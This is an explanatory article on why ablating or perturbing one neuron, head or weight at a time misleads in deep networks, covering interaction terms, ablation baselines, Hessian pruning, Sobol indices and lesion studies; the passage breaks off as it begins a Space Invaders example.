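# Limits of changing one weight or neuron at a time in deep networks, and the alternatives

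## What is changed and what is measured when one part of a network is perturbed

In one-at-a-time perturbation, a researcher changes a single weight or unit in a trained neural network, keeps everything else as trained, and measures how much the output changes. Repeating this for each part lets the researcher rank the parts by effect. Modellers in engineering and climate science do the same with their equations and call it one-factor-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. Lesion studies in neuroscience use similar reasoning, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explicitly notes. If an animal or person loses some behaviour after damage to a brain region, that counts as evidence that the region helps to produce it. The method is much easier to apply to artificial networks, because anyone who has a network's weights can silence any neuron and record all the others. Silencing one chosen neuron in a living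 brain is technically hard, as *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) points out.

### Weights, units and the forward pass

A neural network transforms one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units, or neurons. Every unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. A forward pass computes all the activations for one input, from the first layer to the last.

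The ReLU, a common nonlinear function, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. If a ReLU unit receives the inputs 2 and 1 through the weights 0.4 and −1, its sum is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so its activation is 0.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out the view of the transformer that most later work adopts, in which each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands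 in large ones.

Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, or feedforward blocks) add to the stream. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, which copy information from the stream at earlier positions into the stream at the current one. Information passes between positions only through these heads. The MLP works on each position separately and typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron's activation scales a fixed vector of outgoing weights, and the MLP's output is the sum of the scaled vectors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) works through this description. "Component" means any part a researcher picks out for an experiment, such as a unit, a head, an MLP or a whole layer.

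After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding 5 to every logit would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. Researchers therefore tend to track the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", that might be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

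*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) and Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) both recommend the logit difference, because components' contributions to the residual stream add up and the logit difference is very nearly additive in them. Probability is not additive, so a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components contribute. However, a change that damages the model indiscriminately can lower the wrong answer's score and so look like an improvement in the logit difference. The usual measure of performance on running text is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a random choice among ten equally likely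 tokens.

### Weights, activations and the size of the change

Changing a weight is a different experiment from changing an activation. A weight is part of the function the network computes, so changing it alters the computation on every input and at every token position. An activation belongs to a single run, so a researcher can overwrite it at one position for one prompt and leave the model unchanged for the next. The two changes are equivalent in one case: setting all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as setting its activation to zero on every input. In a model with a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, each MLP neuron has 1,000 outgoing weights, and deleting one of them cuts the neuron off from only one dimension.

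A researcher can measure the influence of one part of a network in three ways. The first is to compute the partial derivative, which is the slope of the output for a vanishingly small change in that part. One backward pass through the network gives this derivative for every weight at once. The second is to make a finite change of a stated size to the part and run the network again. The third is to remove the part, by setting a weight to zero or replacing an activation with an uninformative value. Removing an activation is usually called ablation.

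The three can give different results even for the small unit with inputs 2 and 1. The derivative of its activation with respect to the first weight is zero, because the sum is negative and a tiny change leaves it negative. Raising that weight from 0.4 to 0.6 makes the sum 0.2 and switches the unit on, but removing the weight leaves the activation at 0. The derivative for the second weight is also zero, yet removing that weight raises the activation to 0.8, so a researcher who computed only the derivatives would miss that both weights can affect the activation.

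Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that a gradient is local, even when averaged over many inputs, and so can misjudge a component's overall importance in a highly nonlinear model. Methods such as integrated gradients partly correct this. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual input, which captures some of the model's behavior away from that input. But most work on component importance uses ablation, where the difficulty is choosing the replacement value.

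### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average activation over some set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another input, usually one drawn at random.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, and resampling replaces it with the deviation from a different input. Zeroing therefore tests what happens if the head is gone, while the other two test whether the network's output depends on what the head computed for this particular input. If every prompt in the reference set is an English sentence about a landmark, mean and resample ablation leave intact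 whatever the head contributes to all such sentences.

Zeroing a head and replacing its output with its mean can give very different results. In an example that *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) takes from Neel Nanda, a head always adds about 100 to the residual stream, whatever the input, so its output carries no information about the text. Zeroing the head gives every later layer a stream that is off by 100, unlike anything in training, and performance may collapse. Replacing the output with its mean changes almost nothing. In a small transformer trained to continue number sequences, the paper reports that mean ablation of the first-layer heads raised the mean squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The error doubled but remained very small, which suggests that those heads do little that depends on the input.

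Zero is not inherently a neutral value in a transformer, and a component may never take it in normal operation. Because all components share the residual stream, zeroing one can also disrupt others. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains how zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones outside their normal range.

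Li and Janson distinguish two effects of replacing a component's value. Replacement always causes "deletion", the loss of information about the input, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. It may also cause "spoofing", where the new value makes the network treat the input as a different one, or puts later layers into a state that no training input ever produced. To see how much spoofing occurs, Li and Janson searched for the constant that increases the loss least when it replaces a component. They tested GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median head or MLP, the extra loss under the best constant was 11.1% of the extra loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. All of these replacements remove the same information, so for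 the median component, close to nine-tenths of the extra loss under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value, not from the lost information.

Resampling uses values that the network really produces, but each one carries information about some other prompt, and the results are noisy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and averaged. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation instead, because in preliminary tests the workable forms of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study treats zeroing heads as a deliberately harsh test and takes a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs them under complete removal. That seems a fair use of zero ablation, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much relevant information the heads supplied.

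### Total and direct effect

When a researcher ablates a component and lets the forward pass continue, later layers receive a changed residual stream and may change their own outputs. The resulting shift in the final output is the component's total effect. The direct effect is the shift that remains when the researcher holds all later components at their values from the undisturbed run, so that only the ablated component's own contribution to the stream is missing.

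A two-layer example shows the difference between the total and direct effects. Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1. Layer A adds 2, which makes 3. Layer B then adds minus half of the stream's current value, which is −1.5, so the output is 1.5. If layer A is zeroed, the stream stays at 1, layer B adds −0.5, and the output is 0.5, so the total effect is −1. To measure the direct effect, layer B is held at its original −1.5 while layer A is zeroed. The output is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the direct effect is −2. The total effect is smaller in size because layer B had been cancelling part of layer A's contribution and cancelled less once layer A was zeroed. If layer B always added the exact negative of layer A's contribution, the total effect would be zero and the direct effect would still be −2.

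The part of the effect that travels through layer B, here +1, is the indirect effect. In this sketch the direct and indirect effects sum to the total because every step is linear. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), an early application of these ideas to language models, reports that the two effects approximately sum to the total for the most influential heads of GPT-2 Small, but notes that nothing guarantees this in a nonlinear model.

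Ordinary ablation measures the total effect. A shortcut for measuring the direct effect is to multiply the component's output by the unembedding matrix, with the final normalisation held at its original scale, and see which logits it raises. The two measures can rank components very differently. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones, while the effects of ablating very late layers were almost entirely direct.

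### Necessary, sufficient, or only informative

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, which researchers test by ablation. It is sufficient if supplying its normal value restores the behaviour in a run that would otherwise fail. Researchers test this with activation patching, running the model on a corrupted input and setting the chosen activation to its value from a clean input.

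Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other, and Heimersheim and Nanda show why with an invented mechanism for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the neuron in an otherwise clean run makes the completion fail, so both are necessary. In a run on random words, restoring only the neuron brings "Prize" back. Restoring only the head does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace", so the head is necessary but not sufficient. If two heads can each produce the completion alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

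Showing that components are necessary for a task also requires a comparison, since ablating any large set of components will hurt a model somewhat. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated the components that mattered for a task, then a random set of the same size with the same mix of heads and MLPs, and counted only the difference in accuracy between the two. Most of their sets passed this test. But with one of their two methods for selecting components, ablating the set for a different task did nearly as much harm, within 0.7 percentage points on average. A component can therefore be necessary for a task because the model needs it for tasks in general.

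Carrying information is a weaker property than either of these. Researchers check for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some feature of the input, such as the part of speech of a word, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that any later layer uses it. Barrett and colleagues review an experiment on image classifiers in which neurons that responded selectively to one class of image were hardly more important, under ablation, than neurons with no clear preference. A later measure of importance, the worst drop in performance for any single class, was only weakly related to selectivity (a correlation of about −0.22), and many highly selective neurons were still unimportant.

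### What single changes are good for

The main advantage of perturbing one part at a time is that it takes relatively few evaluations. BERT, an older language model, has 144 heads, so testing each head takes 144 evaluations, while testing every pair would take 10,296. The models in Li and Subramani's study have up to 350,208 MLP neurons, which makes about 61 billion pairs. A sweep over single parts is often the only feasible exhaustive experiment, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for exploration, to find parts that deserve a closer look. To confirm a hypothesis, they suggest patching many components together.

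Sweeps have also been useful in pruning, which makes networks smaller. The BERT experiment, which *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits to Michel and colleagues in 2019, found that most heads contributed little. Barrett and colleagues cite ablation work in which more than 85% of a network's parameters could be removed with minimal loss of performance. Sweeps are also a good way to find fragile parts, because an experiment can show that deleting one weight breaks the model without any theory of how the parts combine.

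A small effect is harder to interpret. It means that the network can do without this part while all the others are in place. Removing a hundred heads together may still severely damage the network's performance, even if removing any one of them alone has little effect.

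## Why single changes mislead in a network small enough to work by hand

Two units are enough to show how a part can matter even when removing it alone has no measurable effect. Suppose that on some input the units a and b both have an activation of 1, and the output y depends only on them. Removing a unit here means setting its activation to zero (zero ablation). Some of the formulas below include a bias, a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum before applying the ReLU.

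### Redundant and joint pairs

In a redundant pair, the output is the sum of the two activations, a and b, capped at 1, so y = min(1, a + b). A single ReLU can implement the cap, since min(1, a + b) = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b). When both units are on, each activation is 1, so the sum is 2 and y is 1. Removing either unit lowers the sum to 1 and leaves y at 1, but removing both brings y to 0. The derivatives of y with respect to a and b are also zero when both units are on, because a tiny change in either activation leaves the sum well above the cap. A sweep over single units would therefore list both as irrelevant, although together they produce the whole output.

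In a joint pair, y = max(0, a + b − 1), so the output needs both units. Removing either one, or both, lowers y from 1 to 0. The two single effects add up to 2, twice the joint effect. A researcher who read single effects as shares of the output would credit each unit with all of it.

The interaction is the part of a joint change that the separate changes do not account for. If v(ab) is the output with both units on, v(a) and v(b) are the outputs with only a or only b on, and v(none) is the output with both off, the interaction is v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none). The table includes a plain sum for comparison.

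| Output | Both on | Only a on | Only b on | Both off | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant pair: min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Joint pair: max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Plain sum: a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The single removals predict the effect of the joint removal only for the plain sum. They understate it for the redundant pair, where the interaction is negative, and overstate it for the joint pair, where the interaction is positive.

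Real networks rarely have such a hard cap, but a smooth one behaves much the same. If y = tanh(2a + 2b), where tanh is a smooth function that levels off at 1, then y is 0.999 with both units on, 0.964 with one and 0 with neither. Removing one unit lowers the output by less than 4%. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that researchers often keep only the components whose effect passes some threshold, so in practice they treat a small effect like this as zero.

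Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's. Asking what would have happened without each rock therefore suggests that neither caused the shattering. In a related case, preemption, the second cause acts only if the first one fails. Mueller classifies self-repair in trained models as preemption.

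### Switching units on instead of off

The results reverse if the researcher starts with both units off and switches one on. In the redundant pair, either unit alone raises y from 0 to 1. In the joint pair, neither unit alone changes anything. (The average of a unit's effect over the two orders, its Shapley value, is 1/2 in both pairs.)

Activation patching allows both experiments in a real model. Denoising restores a clean activation in a corrupted run, which is like switching a component on. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, which is like switching it off. Heimersheim and Nanda analyze the two pairs as logic gates. Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, while denoising does the opposite. They expect AND gates where a later attention head depends on an earlier one, and OR gates where a backup head can take over.

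In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this contrast to sort the connections between components of GPT-2 Small. They ran noising and denoising searches on sentences about Mary and John like the one Li and Janson used. They classed connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as additive. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) still uses this scheme.

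Chen and colleagues then removed one or two connections of the same class into the same component, repeated this 30 times per component, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive connections did significantly more damage than removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect, but this is weak evidence, because a connection is classed as OR only if removing it already showed no large effect in the noising search.

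The sorting also depends on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some additive connections appear only in the noising results and end up in the AND class. To address this, Chen and colleagues kept the same number of connections in both searches, but the mix of classes still varied with the search algorithm. A greedy search, which tests connections one after another, returned similar numbers of all three classes, while a method that uses optimisation to learn which connections to keep returned far more additive ones. These experiments therefore don't establish how common redundancy is in GPT-2 Small.

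Some evidence suggests that strict redundancy is uncommon. In Chen and colleagues' results, additive gates contributed significantly more to the output than the other two kinds. A year earlier, Mueller had argued that several causes of the same effect in a neural network usually add up, so each one's contribution is visible, and that nobody had yet demonstrated a set of simultaneously redundant components in a large language model. But he argues against accepting a few missed components in exchange for a fast search, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the search would then miss the same kinds every time.

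Both papers recommend combining removal with restoration, which only doubles the number of runs and finds both of the pairs above, but can still miss units that matter. For example, suppose three units each have activation 1 when on and 0 when off, and the output is y = min(1, max(0, a + b + c − 1)), which is 1 if at least two units are on and 0 otherwise. Removing any one unit when all three are on leaves y at 1, and switching on any one when all three are off leaves y at 0, so all three units appear irrelevant in both sweeps.

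### A later unit that cancels an earlier one

The units so far sit side by side in one layer, but in a deep network one unit often feeds another. Suppose unit a has value 1, a later unit c copies it, and the output is y = 3a − 2c. The intact output is 3 − 2 = 1. Removing a also sets c to 0, so y falls from 1 to 0, a total effect of 1. If c is held at 1 while a is removed, y falls from 1 to −2, a direct effect of 3. Removing c alone raises y from 1 to 3.

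If the correct output is 1, c is a compensating unit that keeps y at 1, and deleting it makes y three times as large as it should be. Someone who assumed that higher values of y meant better performance would wrongly conclude from this last result that c is harmful and delete it.

The interaction between a and c depends on whether c keeps copying a. If it does, the output is 1 with both units in place, 3 with only a, 0 with only c (which has nothing to copy) and 0 with neither, so the interaction is 1 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −2. If the researcher sets c by hand, the output with only c on is −2 and the other three outputs are unchanged, so the interaction is 1 − 3 + 2 + 0 = 0. The formula for y is a plain sum, so the whole interaction comes from the link between the two units.

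Removing *a* lowers *y* by 1 in the compensating network, but it does the same in a network where *y* = *c* and *a* matters only because *c* passes its value on, so this test isn't enough to distinguish them. For such cases, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, which changes only what one chosen later component receives from *a*. Cutting the direct path from *a* to *y* lowers *y* by 3 in the compensating network and has no effect in the other.

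If y = 3a − 3c, removing a has no total effect, even though c depends on a and y depends on c. Mueller illustrates this with a story he credits to the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. This kind of dependence is not transitive, meaning that the last step in a chain may not depend on the first, even if each step depends on the one before it.

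Mueller expects dependence in neural networks to be non-transitive in general. Each unit receives input from many others, so one input alone rarely determines its value, and information can also bypass any one unit. With 1,000 units per layer, 1,000 paths connect two units with one layer between them, and a million connect two units with two layers between them. The exception is a bottleneck that all the information must pass through. The whole residual stream is such a bottleneck, but it is much harder to interpret than a single unit.

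A search that keeps only components with an effect on the final output can therefore leave out the steps that produce those components' inputs. Mueller found an example in Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had mapped how it continues a numbered list, using features, which are patterns of activation that a separately trained network extracts. Their map showed nothing feeding into a layer-3 feature that promotes the next number. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the output to explain, and found features for individual numbers in layer 0, for sequences of numbers in layer 1 and for increasing sequences in layer 2. The search also turned up a feature for citations, which probably reflects the texts in the sample more than how the model counts. Tracing local effects recovers the missing steps, but including all of them soon makes the map too large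 to read.

### Deleting weights and the terms that single changes miss

Weights interact in the same way. Take a unit with two inputs that always equal 1, weights w1 and w2, and a target output of 2. Its loss, the error that training reduces, is L = (w1 + w2 − 2)²/2. Suppose training ends at w1 = w2 = 1, where the loss is 0. Deleting either weight alone raises the loss to 0.5. Deleting both raises it to 2, although the two single effects add up to only 1. If one weight is deleted and the other adjusts to 2, the loss returns to 0.

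A second-order expansion of the loss shows where the difference comes from. If the two weights change by δ1 and δ2, the loss changes by approximately

g1δ1 + g2δ2 + ½h11δ1² + ½h22δ2² + h12δ1δ2.

The g terms are the slopes of the loss, which are zero if training has ended at a minimum. The h terms are second derivatives, which form the Hessian matrix. Its diagonal entries, h11 and h22, are the curvature of the loss along each weight. The off-diagonal entry, h12, is how fast the slope for one weight changes as the other weight changes.

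In the example, every entry of the Hessian is 1, and the expansion is exact because the loss is quadratic. Deleting both weights means δ1 = δ2 = −1, so the loss rises by ½ + ½ + 1 = 2. Deleting w1 and raising w2 by 1 gives ½ + ½ − 1 = 0. When only one weight changes, the other δ is zero and the cross-term h12δ1δ2 disappears, so changing a single weight by any amount cannot reveal it. For the double deletion, the cross-term equals the interaction between the two weights, 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 1. Since a lower loss is better, the positive sign means the weights are redundant.

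Pruning methods have long neglected these terms. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla looked for the weights whose deletion would increase a network's error least. Their network for recognising handwritten digits had about 2,600 adjustable parameters, so its Hessian had about 6.5 million entries, too many to compute at the time. They therefore assumed that the increase in error from deleting several parameters is the sum of the increases from deleting each alone. This assumption leaves only the diagonal of the Hessian, which takes about as much work to compute as the slopes. The estimated increase in error from deleting a weight w is then hw²/2, where h is that weight's diagonal entry.

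Under this assumption, the predicted loss matched the actual loss reasonably well until Le Cun and colleagues had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%. After that the two diverged, partly because the cross-terms mattered more as more parameters were deleted, and partly because the quadratic approximation failed for larger weights. When they retrained the network after the deletions, it could lose about 60% of its parameters and still perform almost as well as before. The estimates were useful for choosing which parameters to prune, even though they stopped predicting the combined effect of the deletions on the loss.

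Hassibi and Stork dropped the assumption a few years later in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full Hessian H to estimate how much deleting a weight would increase the error if all the other weights were adjusted to compensate. The increase is w²/(2[H⁻¹]), where w is the deleted weight and [H⁻¹] is its diagonal entry in H⁻¹. A companion formula gives the adjustment to every other weight.

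In the two-weight example, the Hessian has no inverse because its two rows are identical. Hassibi and Stork found that this is normal in networks that haven't been pruned much, and they add a small constant to the diagonal to make the matrix invertible. With a constant of 0.0001, the formulas give an increase in error of about 0.0001 for deleting w1 and raise w2 to 1.9999, which is very close to the answer worked out by hand.

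Hassibi and Stork tested Optimal Brain Surgeon on a network with nine weights that had learned XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They compared it with Optimal Brain Damage and with simply deleting the smallest weight, and each method removed a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still compute XOR, and retraining could not repair the other two. When the network was trained from other starting weights, the simpler methods sometimes chose the correct weight, but Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. The Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they examined.

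That is strong evidence against the diagonal assumption in small networks, but the full calculation becomes impractical as networks grow, because a model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. Optimal Brain Surgeon also measures something different from ablation. An increase in loss near zero means that the network could do without the weight if its other weights were adjusted, which is what someone pruning a model wants to know. The trained network may still be using that weight, as the 0.5 rise in the loss shows in the example.

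### The scale of the weights

Even the ranking of single weights by sensitivity can be arbitrary. Multiplying the input to a ReLU by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so a network computes the same function if all the weights into one ReLU layer, and any biases in it, are multiplied by 10 and all the weights out of it are divided by 10. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) states the general rule that the function stays the same when the layers are scaled by positive factors that multiply to one.

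A small network with input x, first weight u and second weight w outputs w × max(0, ux). When x, u and w are all 1, the output is 1, and adding 0.1 to either weight raises it by 0.1. Multiplying u by 10 and dividing w by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input. But at x = 1, adding 0.1 to u now raises the output by only 0.01, while adding 0.1 to w raises it by 1. The output was equally sensitive to the two weights before the rescaling, and is now 100 times more sensitive to w than to u.

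Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved the general version. Multiplying one layer by a factor α and dividing the next by α leaves the function unchanged, but it divides the first layer's slopes by α and its diagonal blocks of the Hessian by α², and multiplies the next layer's by the same amounts. They used this to argue against the idea that networks generalise well when the loss is flat around the trained weights, since rescaling can make the loss around the same function look arbitrarily sharp. The proof is also a problem for any ranking of weights by the effect of a fixed step.

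Some measurements are unaffected by the rescaling. Deleting u or w brings the output to 0 in both versions of the network, and raising either weight by 1% raises the output by 1% in both. The estimate hw²/2 from Optimal Brain Damage doesn't change either, because h shrinks by the same factor as w² grows. Deletions and proportional changes are therefore better than steps of equal size for comparing weights across layers. But they still change only one weight at a time, so they miss the cross-terms.

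### How much of the space a sweep covers

Statisticians object to one-at-a-time designs in every kind of model. Saltelli and Annoni put the objection geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), and Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues restate it with numbers in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017). Suppose a model has three uncertain inputs, each with a range of length 1, so that the possible combinations fill a cube. A modeller starts at the centre and moves one input at a time by up to half a unit. Every point on these paths lies inside the ball that just touches the cube's faces, and that ball fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the corresponding ball fills only 0.25% of the space, and the design covers even less because it visits only a cross of lines inside the ball.

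A one-at-a-time design never reaches the corners of the input space, where several inputs take extreme values together. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only at a particular combination of inputs. Missing the corners does no harm if the model is linear, because the cross of tested points then contains all the information. But the design can't confirm that the model is linear.

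An ablation sweep starts with all the units on, which is a corner rather than the centre, and each removal moves to a neighbouring corner. Ten units have 1,024 on-off combinations, and the sweep visits 11 of them. There is a reasonable argument for staying close to the intact network, since that is the one people use, and a network with half its units missing may behave in ways unrelated to its normal operation. Saltelli and colleagues mention that modellers are similarly attached to the baseline, and that they like the easy interpretation that if only one factor moved, it must have caused the change.

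Sobol indices measure effects over the whole space of factor values. The researcher varies all the factors at once and splits the variance of the output into shares, some due to single factors and others to several factors acting together (Ratto and Saltelli, *An Efficient Approach to Deal with the Curse of Dimensionality*). To find a single factor's share, the researcher averages the output at each value of that factor, takes the variance of those averages, and divides it by the total variance.

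Suppose each unit in the redundant pair is on half the time, independently of the other. The output is 1 in three of the four combinations, so its variance is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. When a is on, the output is always 1, and when a is off, it averages 1/2. The variance of those two averages is 1/16, so a's share of the output variance is one third. b's share is also one third, and the remaining third belongs to the two jointly. In the joint pair, the output is 1 in only one of the four combinations, and it averages 1/2 when a is on and 0 when a is off. The variances and the three shares are therefore the same as in the redundant pair.

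So the indices detect both pairs, including the redundant units that single removals missed, but they don't distinguish one pair from the other, because squaring in the variance removes the sign of the interaction. The indices also depend on how often the units are on. If each unit is on 90% of the time, which keeps the network closer to its intact state, the joint share rises to 9/11 in the redundant pair and falls to 1/19 in the joint pair. A researcher who reports Sobol indices therefore needs to state how often each unit was on.

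### Counting the combinations

Testing every combination would solve this problem, but the number of combinations grows too fast. A layer with 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs, 166,167,000 triples and about 41 billion sets of four. At 1,000 runs per second, the pairs take a little over 8 minutes, the triples almost 2 days and the sets of four about 16 months. Any limit on the size of the sets tested could also miss an effect. If ten units with activation 1 feed an output capped at 1, removing any nine of them doesn't change the output, so a researcher could test every set of up to nine units without seeing an effect.

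Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. It removes one component, leaves it out if the output hardly changes, and then tests the next. In the redundant pair, greedy search drops whichever unit it tests first and keeps the other, so the result depends on the order of testing. Chen and colleagues saw this kind of instability when they repeated their searches with 30 random seeds. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the sentences about Mary and John, combining noising and denoising reduced the average difference between two runs of greedy search by about 22 connections.

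Another option is to remove units in groups, as statisticians do when they design experiments with many factors. Splitting 1,000 units into ten groups of 100 leaves only 1,024 combinations of groups, few enough to test them all. If two units are redundant, removing the one or two groups that contain them reveals their combined effect. But this only narrows the search to 100 or 200 units, and finding the two responsible takes further experiments within those units.

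## Lesioning a game-playing network one part at a time and in combination

A microprocessor is a good test for lesion studies because engineers already know what each of its parts does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the simulated chip could still boot Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games.

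Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, and a game fails without the transistor if it needs that circuit. Jonas and Kording call the lesion result "grossly misleading" because it could lead someone who knew nothing about computers to conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors. The transistors that one game needs are also a poor guide to which ones another game will need. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, because a failure would then have pointed to the circuit for that operation.

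Removing transistors in combination would solve only part of this problem. It could show whether some of the 1,565 apparently irrelevant transistors have substitutes or whether the three games don't use them. But even a complete list of the combinations that stop Donkey Kong wouldn't explain how the chip adds numbers.

### Selective units in image classifiers

Researchers had similar trouble with image classifiers. The experiment on selective neurons that Barrett and colleagues review comes from *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018). Morcos and colleagues measured a unit's selectivity as (m − r)/(m + r), where m is its average activation for the class that activates it most and r is its average activation over all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores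 1. In convolutional networks, they counted each filter, a small set of weights applied at every position in the image, as one unit.

Morcos and colleagues silenced the units one at a time. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. They used zero ablation because mean ablation did more damage in their networks, the opposite of what Li and Janson found in GPT-2 Small.

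Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point drop in one of 365 equally common classes changes overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts the overall damage from removing it, but found that it predicts the damage to the worst-affected class fairly well.

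They also removed units in groups, each time adding the unit that most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. On average, removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. Amjad and colleagues (2018) also removed units cumulatively and found that selectivity seemed to help after all, though *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes the benefit as mild.

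Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, suspected that these studies conflicted because they relied on single removals, which can miss redundant units. Removing a unit from a trained network also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. So they added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises selectivity. On CIFAR-10, they could reduce average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of about 2%. Increasing selectivity above its usual level lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

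This is good evidence that image classifiers can work without selective units. A particular trained network may still rely on the ones it has, as the network with the bed unit clearly did when classifying youth hostels.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested removing units singly and in pairs. Their digit classifier had hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and was 94.6% accurate. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 points, while removing another lowered it by 1.4, which made that unit look like a good candidate for pruning. Removing two units together lowered accuracy by more than the sum of the two single drops, as in the redundant pair worked through by hand above. This can't be explained by the fact that accuracy can't fall much below chance, because that limit would make joint effects look smaller.

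### Single lesions in a network that plays Space Invaders

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) applied single and combined lesions to the same network, so the results can be compared directly. The network plays Space Invaders, a game where the player shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. A separate network compresses each frame into six numbers. The playing network receives the numbers for two frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way the shots are moving. It has 12 input neurons, six output neurons for the six possible actions, and one neuron in between.

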